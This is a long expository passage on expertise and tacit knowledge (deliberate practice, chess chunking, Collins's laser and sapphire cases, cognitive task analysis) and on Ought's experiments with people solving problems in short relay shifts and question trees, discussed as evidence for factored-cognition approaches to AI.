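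The estimate can't confirm the theory, because the ten minutes was a guess and the number of patterns is uncertain by a factor of ten. But it does imply that players could become masters in less than a month of full-time study if they only had to store each pattern once. Most of the 11,000 hours must therefore go on something other than memorising, such as finding out which patterns matter and making them reliable.

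Earlier players did some of that work for everyone by discovering good patterns and writing them down. In the Buenos Aires survey, stronger players owned more chess books and used databases of games more often. But each person still has to store the patterns in their own memory, whereas training changes a model's weights once and every copy then has the result.

### How far practice accounts for skill

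Individual players varied widely around the averages. The fastest of the 34 reached master level after 3,016 hours and the slowest after 23,608, nearly eight times as many. Some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without reaching it. People may misremember how much they practiced, but probably not by enough to explain all of this variation.

Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer had put much more weight on practice in a famous 1993 article. They argued that differences between performers, even very good ones, come largely from differences in "deliberate practice", meaning activities designed to improve performance, as opposed to performing or playing for pleasure. They asked three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin how much they had practised alone. The best students had practised most, the good ones less, and the future music teachers least.

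In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study in Cleveland with three groups of 13. This time neither the interviewers nor the violinists knew who belonged to which group. The average hours of practice alone up to the age of 18 were:

| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
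| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Both groups had practised about twice as much as the less accomplished group. Group membership accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48 per cent in Berlin.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies in 2014 and found a correlation of 0.38 between practice and performance, so differences in practice accounted for 14 per cent of the differences in performance (0.38 squared). Hambrick and colleagues give corrected shares of 24 per cent for games, 23 per cent for music, 20 per cent for sports, 5 per cent for education and 1 per cent for professions. A later analysis, which *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) defends, put the share at 18 per cent for sports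 but only 1 per cent among elite athletes.

Ericsson replied that these studies had measured the wrong thing. In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), he distinguished total hours from practice in which a teacher chooses tasks for an individual student, who has a clear goal and gets immediate feedback on each attempt. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) objected that the 2014 analysis used a definition quite different from the original. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020) added that the broader definition included activities such as attending lectures. This objection seems especially strong for professions, because people can do a job for years without anyone setting them exercises or correcting their mistakes.

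Ericsson and Harwell kept only 14 of the 88 studies, including some of practice without a teacher, and found a correlation of 0.54. They then corrected it for errors in measurement. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how consistently each thing can be measured. With 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance,

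0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78,

and 0.78 squared is 61 per cent. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of such practice reports at 0.7 to 0.8. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.675 and the share falls to 46 per cent. They also complain that Ericsson had once rejected all but one of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his own view.

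But both sides agree that nobody becomes an expert without training. They disagree about why some people end up better than others, which is a separate question from how any one person improves. If everyone in a chess club had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even though they had all needed it. The claim that slow change is necessary is about how one person improves, so even the 1 per cent figure for professions is no evidence against it.

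The spread in practice hours matters more for deciding whom to imitate, because a developer can't judge how good a demonstrator is by counting hours. After three years of serious play, the future masters in Campitelli and Gobet's survey were rated 83 points higher than players who never earned a title, enough to score about 62 per cent against them. The two groups had practised about equally during those years, but the future masters had started younger.

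Even the fastest master needed about 3,000 hours of practice, the equivalent of 12,000 fifteen-minute episodes, all completed by one person. If 12,000 people each practised the violin for fifteen minutes, none of them would learn to play it, even though their combined practice would also total 3,000 hours.

### Inheriting expertise and extending it

A developer could record a chess master's thinking in fifteen-minute episodes and train a model to imitate them. If the training works, the model's reasoning will cover the moves a master would consider, even though the model never spent 11,000 hours at a chessboard. Chase and Simon attributed the master's quick perception to "years of constant practice", and a model that copies this perception benefits from those years. Similarly, a model that imitates one of Chi's PhD students could treat a ramp problem as a problem about energy.

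The chess model may not learn everything the master has stored. Suppose each recording covers 20 positions with eight chunks each. Then 10,000 recordings would show chunks 1.6 million times, or 32 times for each of the master's 50,000 patterns if all were equally common. They aren't, so the recordings would repeat ordinary pawn chains constantly and leave out some rare patterns entirely. Those rare patterns may be what makes the master better than a strong amateur in an unusual position. Games and books in the training data could fill some of these gaps.

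A model that imitates an expert well in short episodes may not be able to take the expert's skill further by chaining those episodes together. The chess masters in Campitelli and Gobet's study gained about seven rating points for each year of serious practice. At that rate, a master would score about 60 per cent against their own earlier self after ten years, though this is a rough estimate because different players contributed to the average in different years. A model trained on the earlier self would still evaluate the board as that player did, however many episodes it ran.

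A tree of copies could probably make up those 70 points by examining more moves. It might beat the older master, which would be enough in chess. But each copy would still overlook the patterns the younger master had not yet stored. In science, many copies could spend a long time on the ideas they find promising and all miss the same idea.

Imitating an expert also doesn't show that short episodes could turn a beginner into one. To test that, researchers would have to start with beginners, or with a model that imitates beginners, and see how far they got by leaving each other notes. They could measure progress with Chi's sorting task by having later members of the chain sort new problems without the notes and checking whether they began to group them by law, as the PhD students did.

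What we can conclude from the success of short episodes depends on whose years of practice went into them. If imitated physics professors solve a hard problem in fifteen-minute pieces, that is good evidence that a tree can combine what professors already know, but much weaker evidence that it could do the work of a new field's first professor, who would have no earlier expert to imitate.

### A table in place of a memory

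If a beginner can't store 50,000 patterns in an episode, someone else could write them in a table for the beginner to consult. The table can be compared to an expert's memory, which *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* describes as a kind of indexed database that the expert accesses by recognising something.

A paper table would be seriously slow to use. Reading all 50,000 entries at one per second would take almost 14 hours. A good index might cut this to 30 seconds per pattern, but a master takes about two. The difference adds up because a player has to recognise patterns again after each imagined move, since every new position may suggest the next move. An analysis of 50 imagined positions with eight patterns in each requires 400 recognitions, which would take the master about 13 minutes and a beginner with the index three hours and 20 minutes. Eight helpers could look up the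 patterns in each position at the same time, but the positions would still come one after another, so the work would take 25 minutes, which is too long for one episode.

A computer removes this difficulty. If a chunk is a particular set of pieces on particular squares, a program can compare a position with all 50,000 chunks in well under a second. Each entry could also list the moves that usually go with the pattern. The beginner would then have something like a master's first thoughts, but someone would still have to choose when several matching entries listed different moves.

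Physics problems are harder to look up. A beginner who sees a block sliding down a ramp towards a spring will look under ramps or springs and find many problems that need different laws. Chi's two problems that differed only in the final question would lead to the same entry, though they need different laws. The beginner would look under "energy" for the two problems that mentioned energy but were solved using momentum, and would find the wrong law. The table might contain every law of mechanics and still not help, because the beginner would need the skill it was meant to replace to find the right entry.

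An expert could improve the index by adding questions for the beginner to answer, such as whether any outside force acts on the objects or whether friction turns some of the energy into heat. This might work quite well for a first course in mechanics, since there are only a few laws and teachers know the usual mistakes. But somebody first has to know which questions separate the cases, and experts may be unable to say what they respond to. A tree working on an unfamiliar subject would have to find those questions itself, and until then, its members would keep filing their notes under ramps and springs.

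## Whether skill can be put into words

To build a better index for beginners, an expert has to say what she looks for in a problem, but people can often do things they can't explain. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. If much of expertise is tacit, a tree of short episodes would have difficulty reproducing it, because only what is written down passes from one episode to another.

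### Balancing by formula

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side has to steer a curve towards that side. For a speed v and a lean of angle α, the radius of the curve is

r = v² / (g tan α),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, that is about 29 metres. Few cyclists know the rule, and Polanyi points out that it wouldn't help someone who can't ride. A learner who stopped to work out the radius would be on the ground before she finished.

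He makes the same point with spectacles that swap left and right. People who put them on know at once that whatever they see on the right is really on the left, but they can't use their hands properly or walk across a room, and no further information would help them. The psychologist George Stratton tried inverting spectacles in the 1890s and could find his way about after eight days. If a hundred people each wore the spectacles for fifteen minutes and left notes for the next, the notes would not make the last person any less clumsy than the first.

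In both cases, a large part of the trouble is that people can't apply the rule fast enough. A computer can apply the bicycle formula many times a second, or swap left and right in a picture as fast as the picture arrives. So a rule that is useless to a person may be enough for a program, provided someone has found the rule.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules for using a language, belongs to a society.

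Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, holds that people could in principle make the first two kinds of tacit knowledge explicit. He sees no way to do this for the third, collective kind "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain social life scientifically tomorrow. A single skill usually involves all three kinds. For example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but someone still has to judge how imperfect a loaf can be, which depends on what people in that society will accept.

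*Analysing Tacit Knowledge* answered friendly reviewers, but others reject Collins's third category. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that he confuses the collective with the social. If so, his evidence shows only that people learn such things by dealing with one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. The dispute has limited bearing on short episodes, since on either view a newcomer learns by taking part for a long time.

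### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Collins's first case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories with working lasers had learned from visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories.

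In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Rivalry accounts for some of the gaps. One scientist said that he told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the builders often didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths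 of aluminium banister rail. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, couldn't make it work and gave up.

The early papers were poor instructions because the scientists who wrote them mainly wanted credit for being first, so the study is better evidence of what scientists do write than of what they could write. Collins later put much of the builders' knowledge in the relational category. The members of a tree have no rivals to hide things from, and if the reader is a copy of the writer, both will tend to put the capacitor in the same place without thinking, so leaving out that detail matters less. This is less true once one copy has spent an episode on the problem and the other hasn't.

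### Pork fat and patience

The sapphire case is harder to explain by secrecy or careless writing. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Moscow team reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while for some 20 years nobody in the West got above about 50 million.

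In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Over three weeks, the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging the crystal but reached only 20 million. The crystal turned out to be worse than Checkhov had told them. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they passed 100 million.

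The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any friction at the thread weakens its vibration. Checkhov used much shorter threads than the Glasgow group. He accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and allowed more attempts. He kept making tiny adjustments for days after the others would have accepted their result. He also greased the thread, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose, and a physicist who had learned from him could judge the amount only by looking at the band of grease the thread left.

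Some of this was already in print. The Russians' book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a drawing with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a rough diagram. But readers had no way to tell how much care each detail deserved.

As a partial remedy, Collins suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment was. They might write that the first success took 165 runs over 17 months and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A tree could easily include such reports, and they would help, because a newcomer who fails three times in fifteen minutes will otherwise conclude that the method is wrong. Contact also wasn't the only route to the result, since an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

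MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argue, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" even if the documents survived, and anyone who resumed the work would partly have to reinvent them. In *The Independent*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. A tree of short episodes resembles a weapons program whose designers have all left, because each episode ends after fifteen minutes and leaves only a written record.

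### The sugar factory

These histories can't show whether the scientists were unable to explain their skill or had simply never tried hard enough. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, measured skill and explanation separately. One of their tasks was to manage a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

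new P = 2W − old P,

with both numbers kept between 1 and 12 and a random error of one unit on most turns. The target is 9,000 tons. Leaving the error aside, a manager who has just produced 5,000 tons and employs 700 workers gets 14 − 5 = 9, which is on target. If she sensibly keeps the same workers, output falls back to 5,000.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction made them better at answering questions, but it improved their control of the factory only when they also talked aloud as they worked. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that many people, when asked how they ran the factory, said they were "unable to put it into words".

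Dienes and Berry also describe an experiment in which Stanley, Mathews and colleagues had learners stop after every block of ten trials and give complete instructions for the task, which a partner then followed from a transcript. The instructions helped the partner only if the learner gave them about four blocks, or 40 trials, after the learner's own performance improved. Learners could eventually put their skill into words, but if an episode ended during those 40 trials, the improvement would be lost.

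Critics have a simpler explanation for part of the original result. With twelve levels of output and twelve sizes of workforce, the factory has 144 possible situations. A good manager sees few of them because she keeps returning to the target. Buchner and colleagues argue that this is why she does badly on questions about the rest. In their own experiment, people met only about 20 different situations in 30 trials. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, found little evidence for a sharp split between having a skill and being able to describe it. People answered much better when asked about situations they had already handled successfully, which suggests that they remembered particular cases.

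The managers found their skill hard to express, but it could be put into words. A list of 144 cases fits on one page, and someone who knows the equation can replace the list with one rule, "employ the average of the last output and the target", with workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Berry and Broadbent's instructions explained how the factory worked, which evidently isn't the same as telling people what to do next.

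Other skills are harder to put into words. Dienes and Berry report an experiment they ran with Broadbent, in which people spent ten minutes studying strings of letters generated by hidden rules and then judged whether new strings fitted those rules. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers applied the rules these people said they had used, the score was 53 per cent. The stated rules therefore accounted for three of the participants' thirteen percentage points above chance.

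### What surgeons leave out

Both tasks are artificial, and the people doing them had practised for about an hour at most. Surgeons have practised for years and are used to teaching. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, then compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and between three and four of the five decisions.

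A structured interview called cognitive task analysis, which takes an expert through a task with systematic questions, recovered some of this. It raised the share of steps the experts described from 44 per cent unprompted to 66 per cent. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found similar results with ten trauma surgeons and a different operation in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. Surgeons who described the operation unaided omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions, while a cognitive task analysis interview with one surgeon gave a far more complete account.

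The samples are tiny, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. The true gap may be even larger, because the list of 46 steps came from interviews with three other surgeons and would leave out any step that no surgeon could describe. However, if some members of a tree imitate a surgeon well, others can interview those copies as often as they like and combine the answers, which medical schools can't do. This should recover a good deal of relational knowledge. The omitted decisions are the most worrying, because a reader may notice that an action is missing but will overlook a choice they don't know they have to make.

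### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Philosophers have argued about whether skill is a separate kind of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing how to do something could not be a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his best-known argument, which starts from the premise that considering a fact is itself something a person can do intelligently or not. If doing anything intelligently required considering a fact first, considering that fact intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin.

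Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a cyclist knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this fact in a practical manner. The disagreement may arise partly because people confuse knowing how to do something with being able to do it, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Know How* suggests. For example, a pianist who has broken both hands still knows how to play, though she can't currently do it.

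The practical question hardly changes whoever is right, because a fact that a person can grasp only in a practical way is no easier to send in a message than a skill is. If the cyclist can express what she knows only by saying "like this" as she rides, her note will contain those words but not the demonstration. Ryle's argument is more useful here than his conclusion because it applies to any set of instructions. A tree can add instructions for following the instructions, but eventually someone must read a sentence and do the right thing without further instructions.

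### The hopeless proof

The proposals combine imitation and decomposition, which treat tacit knowledge very differently. Imitation copies what a person does without needing an explanation. Collins lists a kind of laboratory knowledge that people pass on this way, when a visitor picks up a habit and neither side realises that it matters. Decomposition splits a task among episodes and passes everything between them in messages.

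Suppose a manuscript reaches an experienced referee. Its author wants to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy

x³ + y³ = z³.

The claim is true, but the author plans to prove it by finding a number m such that the two sides can never leave the same remainder when divided by m. The referee reads the first page and thinks the plan looks hopeless, though she may not yet be able to say why.

To imitate her, a developer could record her reactions to 2,000 manuscripts at fifteen minutes each, which would take 500 hours. Training would adjust the model until its reactions matched hers. If plans of this sort share some feature that she responds to, the model can learn to respond to it too, though neither she nor the developer has named it. The model would also copy her prejudices. It could learn only from what was in the recordings, so if she dislikes a plan because she spent a summer on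 it as a student, the model would have to infer that from her verdicts.

Now suppose a tree of careful newcomers receives the manuscript. The person at the top assigns m = 7, m = 9 and m = 13 to three helpers. They find that m = 7 doesn't settle the matter but does show that one of the three numbers must be divisible by 7. Similarly, m = 9 shows that one must be divisible by 3, and m = 13 shows that one must be divisible by 13. These results are correct and look like progress, so the person at the top orders a thousand more values of m. Nobody has made a mistake, but the plan cannot work, and noticing that isn't part of anyone's job.

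The reason fits on one line. Take x = 1, y = m and z = 1. Then the left side is 1 + m³ and the right side is 1, which leave the same remainder when divided by m, whatever m is. Once somebody has written this down, any newcomer can check it without the referee's instinct. The hard part for the tree's helpers was knowing that such a line was worth looking for. A well-run tree might assign one helper to attack every plan as a whole, and that helper could well succeed here. But in research, the referee's doubt is often all anyone has to go on, and finding the explanation may take years.

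The referee's doubt can survive decomposition if one member of the tree is a model of the referee and is shown the entire plan. That member can pass the word "hopeless" up the tree as easily as any other. The doubt is lost when someone divides the plan before the referee has seen it, just as Wei Dai's translator loses a feeling for French when someone divides the sentence. A manager who doesn't share the referee's sense of what belongs together has no good way to choose where to divide the plan.

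The word also doesn't help the reader spot the next hopeless plan. A mathematician who tried fifty plans might start to sense which ones were going wrong, but in a tree each failure happens to a different copy. Distillation could restore some of that sense, since a model trained on the outcomes might learn a pattern that no message contained.

Imitation also has limits. Dienes and Berry describe experiments by Berry in which people who watched somebody else run a task like the sugar factory did no better when their own turn came. Typing in the other person's decisions didn't help either. Watching did help with an easier version, where people could readily notice how their choices affected the result. A model in training has an advantage over these people because it has to predict each choice, and its weights change when it is wrong. Still, the experiments give reason not to assume that seeing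 enough examples of a skill is sufficient to learn it.

### What language models picked up from text

Developers train a language model to predict text, without giving it the rules of English. It learns to write grammatical sentences, choose a suitable tone for a condolence letter and recognise that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request. Collins wrote in 2001 that people can pass on the ability to speak acceptably only through "apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Training on text involves an enormous amount of emulation but little that resembles apprenticeship.

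So models have acquired much of the collective kind of tacit knowledge through imitation, although Collins considered it the hardest to make explicit. This shows that a skill can move from people to a machine without anyone putting it into words, which is what imitation needs. It doesn't refute Collins, because the rules are still not explicit. They are somewhere in the weights, and neither the developers nor the model can list them. However, the skill stays as it was when training stopped, while society keeps changing what counts as polite, or as a good enough loaf.

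Models have picked up relational knowledge more unevenly. A model trained on millions of papers, manuals and forum complaints may be able to supply a detail that one laboratory forgot to tell another, if someone wrote it down. But if every successful builder mounted the capacitor next to the electrode and none mentioned it, the model has no description of that placement to imitate.

Text captures somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body, less well than the other kinds. A model can learn Polanyi's formula and much good advice about cycling without being able to ride a bicycle. It can also read that a thread needs grease without having seen the band from which the Glasgow physicist could tell he had used too little. Recordings of the work, with pictures and measurements of force, would capture more of this knowledge than any description.

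## Experiments with people working in short shifts

Researchers can test whether people are able to solve hard problems by working in short episodes before training a model on them. Ought tried this with volunteers, beginning in 2018 with programming puzzles.

### Ten minutes on a puzzle

Buck Shlegeris got the idea for the first experiment from reading Christiano's blog, and suggested it as a game. A player gets ten minutes with a puzzle and then writes an email to the next player. His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. He didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it in five hours.

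Much of the difficulty in this puzzle is in realizing that two numbers contain the same digits exactly when sorting those digits gives the same string. For example, 41063625 and 56623104 both give 01234566. A program can sort the digits of every cube of up to twelve digits, fewer than 10,000 of them, and look for a string that appears five times. More notes may not help until a player thinks of this, but that player can then explain it in a sentence, and the next player can write the code.

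Ought ran the game from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and most would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Players shared a document for notes and a code editor, and a chain ended when the website accepted an answer. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

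This result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each, about what one person would have needed. If working in relay had merely doubled the time required, most of the problems would still have been unfinished. Some chains were close. On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

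The longest chain had 41 players and used nearly seven hours. Its puzzle was about numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The players' program recorded which digits a number contained, but one line failed to record the first digit. The program would therefore have rejected 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the front. No other ten-digit number qualifies, so a test on ten-digit numbers should have exposed the mistake, but nobody found it. The organisers thought the program had become too large and complicated for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

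One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times needing all ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The same player made the most progress when the task described in the notes was self-contained. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write without understanding the rest. In at least one chain, people wrote a plan for some players to only organise the notes, like the editors in the story of the alchemists.

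Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his colleague Owain Evans concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They hadn't run a rigorous comparison, and some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Ought also found that players needed several attempts to learn to make progress the next person could build on instead of trying to reach a solution themselves. Goldhaber couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the failures.

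### Trees that didn't finish

Everyone in the relay could see the whole problem. Ought's other experiments used Mosaic, a web app that showed each participant only one question in a tree of questions. At the end of 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations took part in seven one-hour sessions. In nearly all the sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

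A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or between 6 and 24 times as long. If Ought meant elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total working time was even longer. The groups finished only a few questions. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that reading-comprehension questions hadn't tested the hardest part of the problem.

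In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge other people's answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it, and one of them tried to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six further questions. Each further question produced two more answers for a new judge to choose between.

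These trees grew too, and one went on for over two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, without reaching a verdict. Ought had hoped that good ways to divide up the questions would emerge as people played, but decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to spend "concentrated time" on finding them. Dividing a problem well seems to be a skill that takes sustained work to develop. Intermittent work by many people hadn't found a good method, but many people could still follow one in short episodes once somebody had found it.

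### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested a simpler arrangement in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations as evidence against each step. Judges saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed.

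| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method did somewhat better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about half the time, and it accepted only one false claim. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent. The extra level of subclaims made no clear difference, although the approach relies on deeper trees being able to do more. The conditions were also favourable in some ways, because the experts worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited small trees.

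Dividing the work led to mistakes when the evidence was spread across a review. One review described some activists as "kids" and "brats", and the false claim was that they were at high school. The rest of the review suggested that they were older, but the evidence was too scattered for the opposing expert to fit into a 200-character quotation. Another reviewer described a series of small humiliations in a woman's life in a way that made the film sound good, though no single sentence gave much indication of its quality. These reviews could be about 5,000 characters long, which a person can read in four minutes. So the difficulty Wei Dai described with dividing a sentence also arises with film reviews.

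Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. In one case, a reviewer was glad that a film's artistic treatment of history had spread despite a ban in China, but four subclaims made it seem that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and none of them would have shown the judge the gap.

### What companies can tell us

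John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, argued in 2022 that anyone familiar with companies should have expected the relay to fail as it did. He presented this as a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions. A participant had told him that players mostly spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody (usually the same person) ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Rohin Shah had said before the first game that this might happen.

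If all four solved problems ended like that, they provide little evidence that people can divide such work. The organisers' record of one of them, Prize Strings, is more encouraging because players quickly built on earlier players' work.

Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He says most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, but it's hard to find where a problem divides cleanly, and hard to tell who has done good work in a field without knowing something about it. A manager who can't tell an expert from a fraud gains little by delegating the choice, because she then has to decide whose choice to trust.

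Wentworth gives the example of a contract. The business owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Businesses would pay a great deal for a general solution to this problem, but he thinks none exists.

A reader who had worked on engineering teams agreed. The reader said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to one another until each understands much of the whole. They need that understanding because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm. The reader expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

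Another reader asked why companies would keep hiring people if dividing work didn't help. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person, and that assembly lines divide production well. He doubted that a group could do as much if no one took on a large part of the work. He also thought that using factored cognition to make AI safe would require every necessary subproblem to be divisible. If there were 100 subproblems, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them were divisible would be only 37 per cent.

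Dai thought the comparison with companies was misleading. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to conflicts of interest, which copies of one person wouldn't have, and a tree can add coordinators very easily. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people whose aims were basically the same. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what each could safely do. They solved this by charging a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home. The charge made clear how much risk each person's choices put on the others, which goodwill alone hadn't done.

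Shah's reply applies more directly to Ought's experiments. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but a developer can work out a good procedure once and have every copy of a model follow it. The relay players had no agreed procedure, and Shah suspected they could have done significantly better with one. He would also have been much more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems. Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, but said that if so much depends on them, testing them on people should be a high priority.

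Ought's trees were also tiny. The one that ran for two months had 195 assignments, while the tree in Ought's thought experiment has 10,101 episodes after two levels of delegation. Wentworth saw no reason to expect size to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The experiments were too small to show whether larger trees would do better. By 2022 Ought was publishing tools for language models that divide up tasks.

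### A faster wheel

Psychologists have found conditions in which a chain of people does make steady progress. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues had people move four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a sloping rail. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel goes faster when the weights are closer to its axis and accelerates more when its centre of mass is higher. Each chain had five people, who each received the previous person's results (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*).

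The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding did not grow. Derex and colleagues tested understanding with ten pairs of wheels, five that differed in how far the mass was from the axis and five that differed in the centre of mass. When people could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked, the wheels improved no faster. Most theories dealt with only one factor, and people who received them explored less. Someone told to keep the weights close to the axis might never try raising the centre of mass.

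This is good evidence that people can improve on one another's results without any growth in understanding. But the task was unusually easy to hand over, because four positions described the whole state of the work and every attempt on the rail produced a speed. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* notes that cumulative improvement can occur without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. To do that, they need some way to recognise success. The relay players learned from Project Euler only whether their final answer was right, so a program with one faulty line scored the same as no program at all.

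Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the players' imperfect understanding was still understanding, and that they had avoided changes that made both speed and acceleration worse. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a similar experiment in which understanding did help people improve the wheel.

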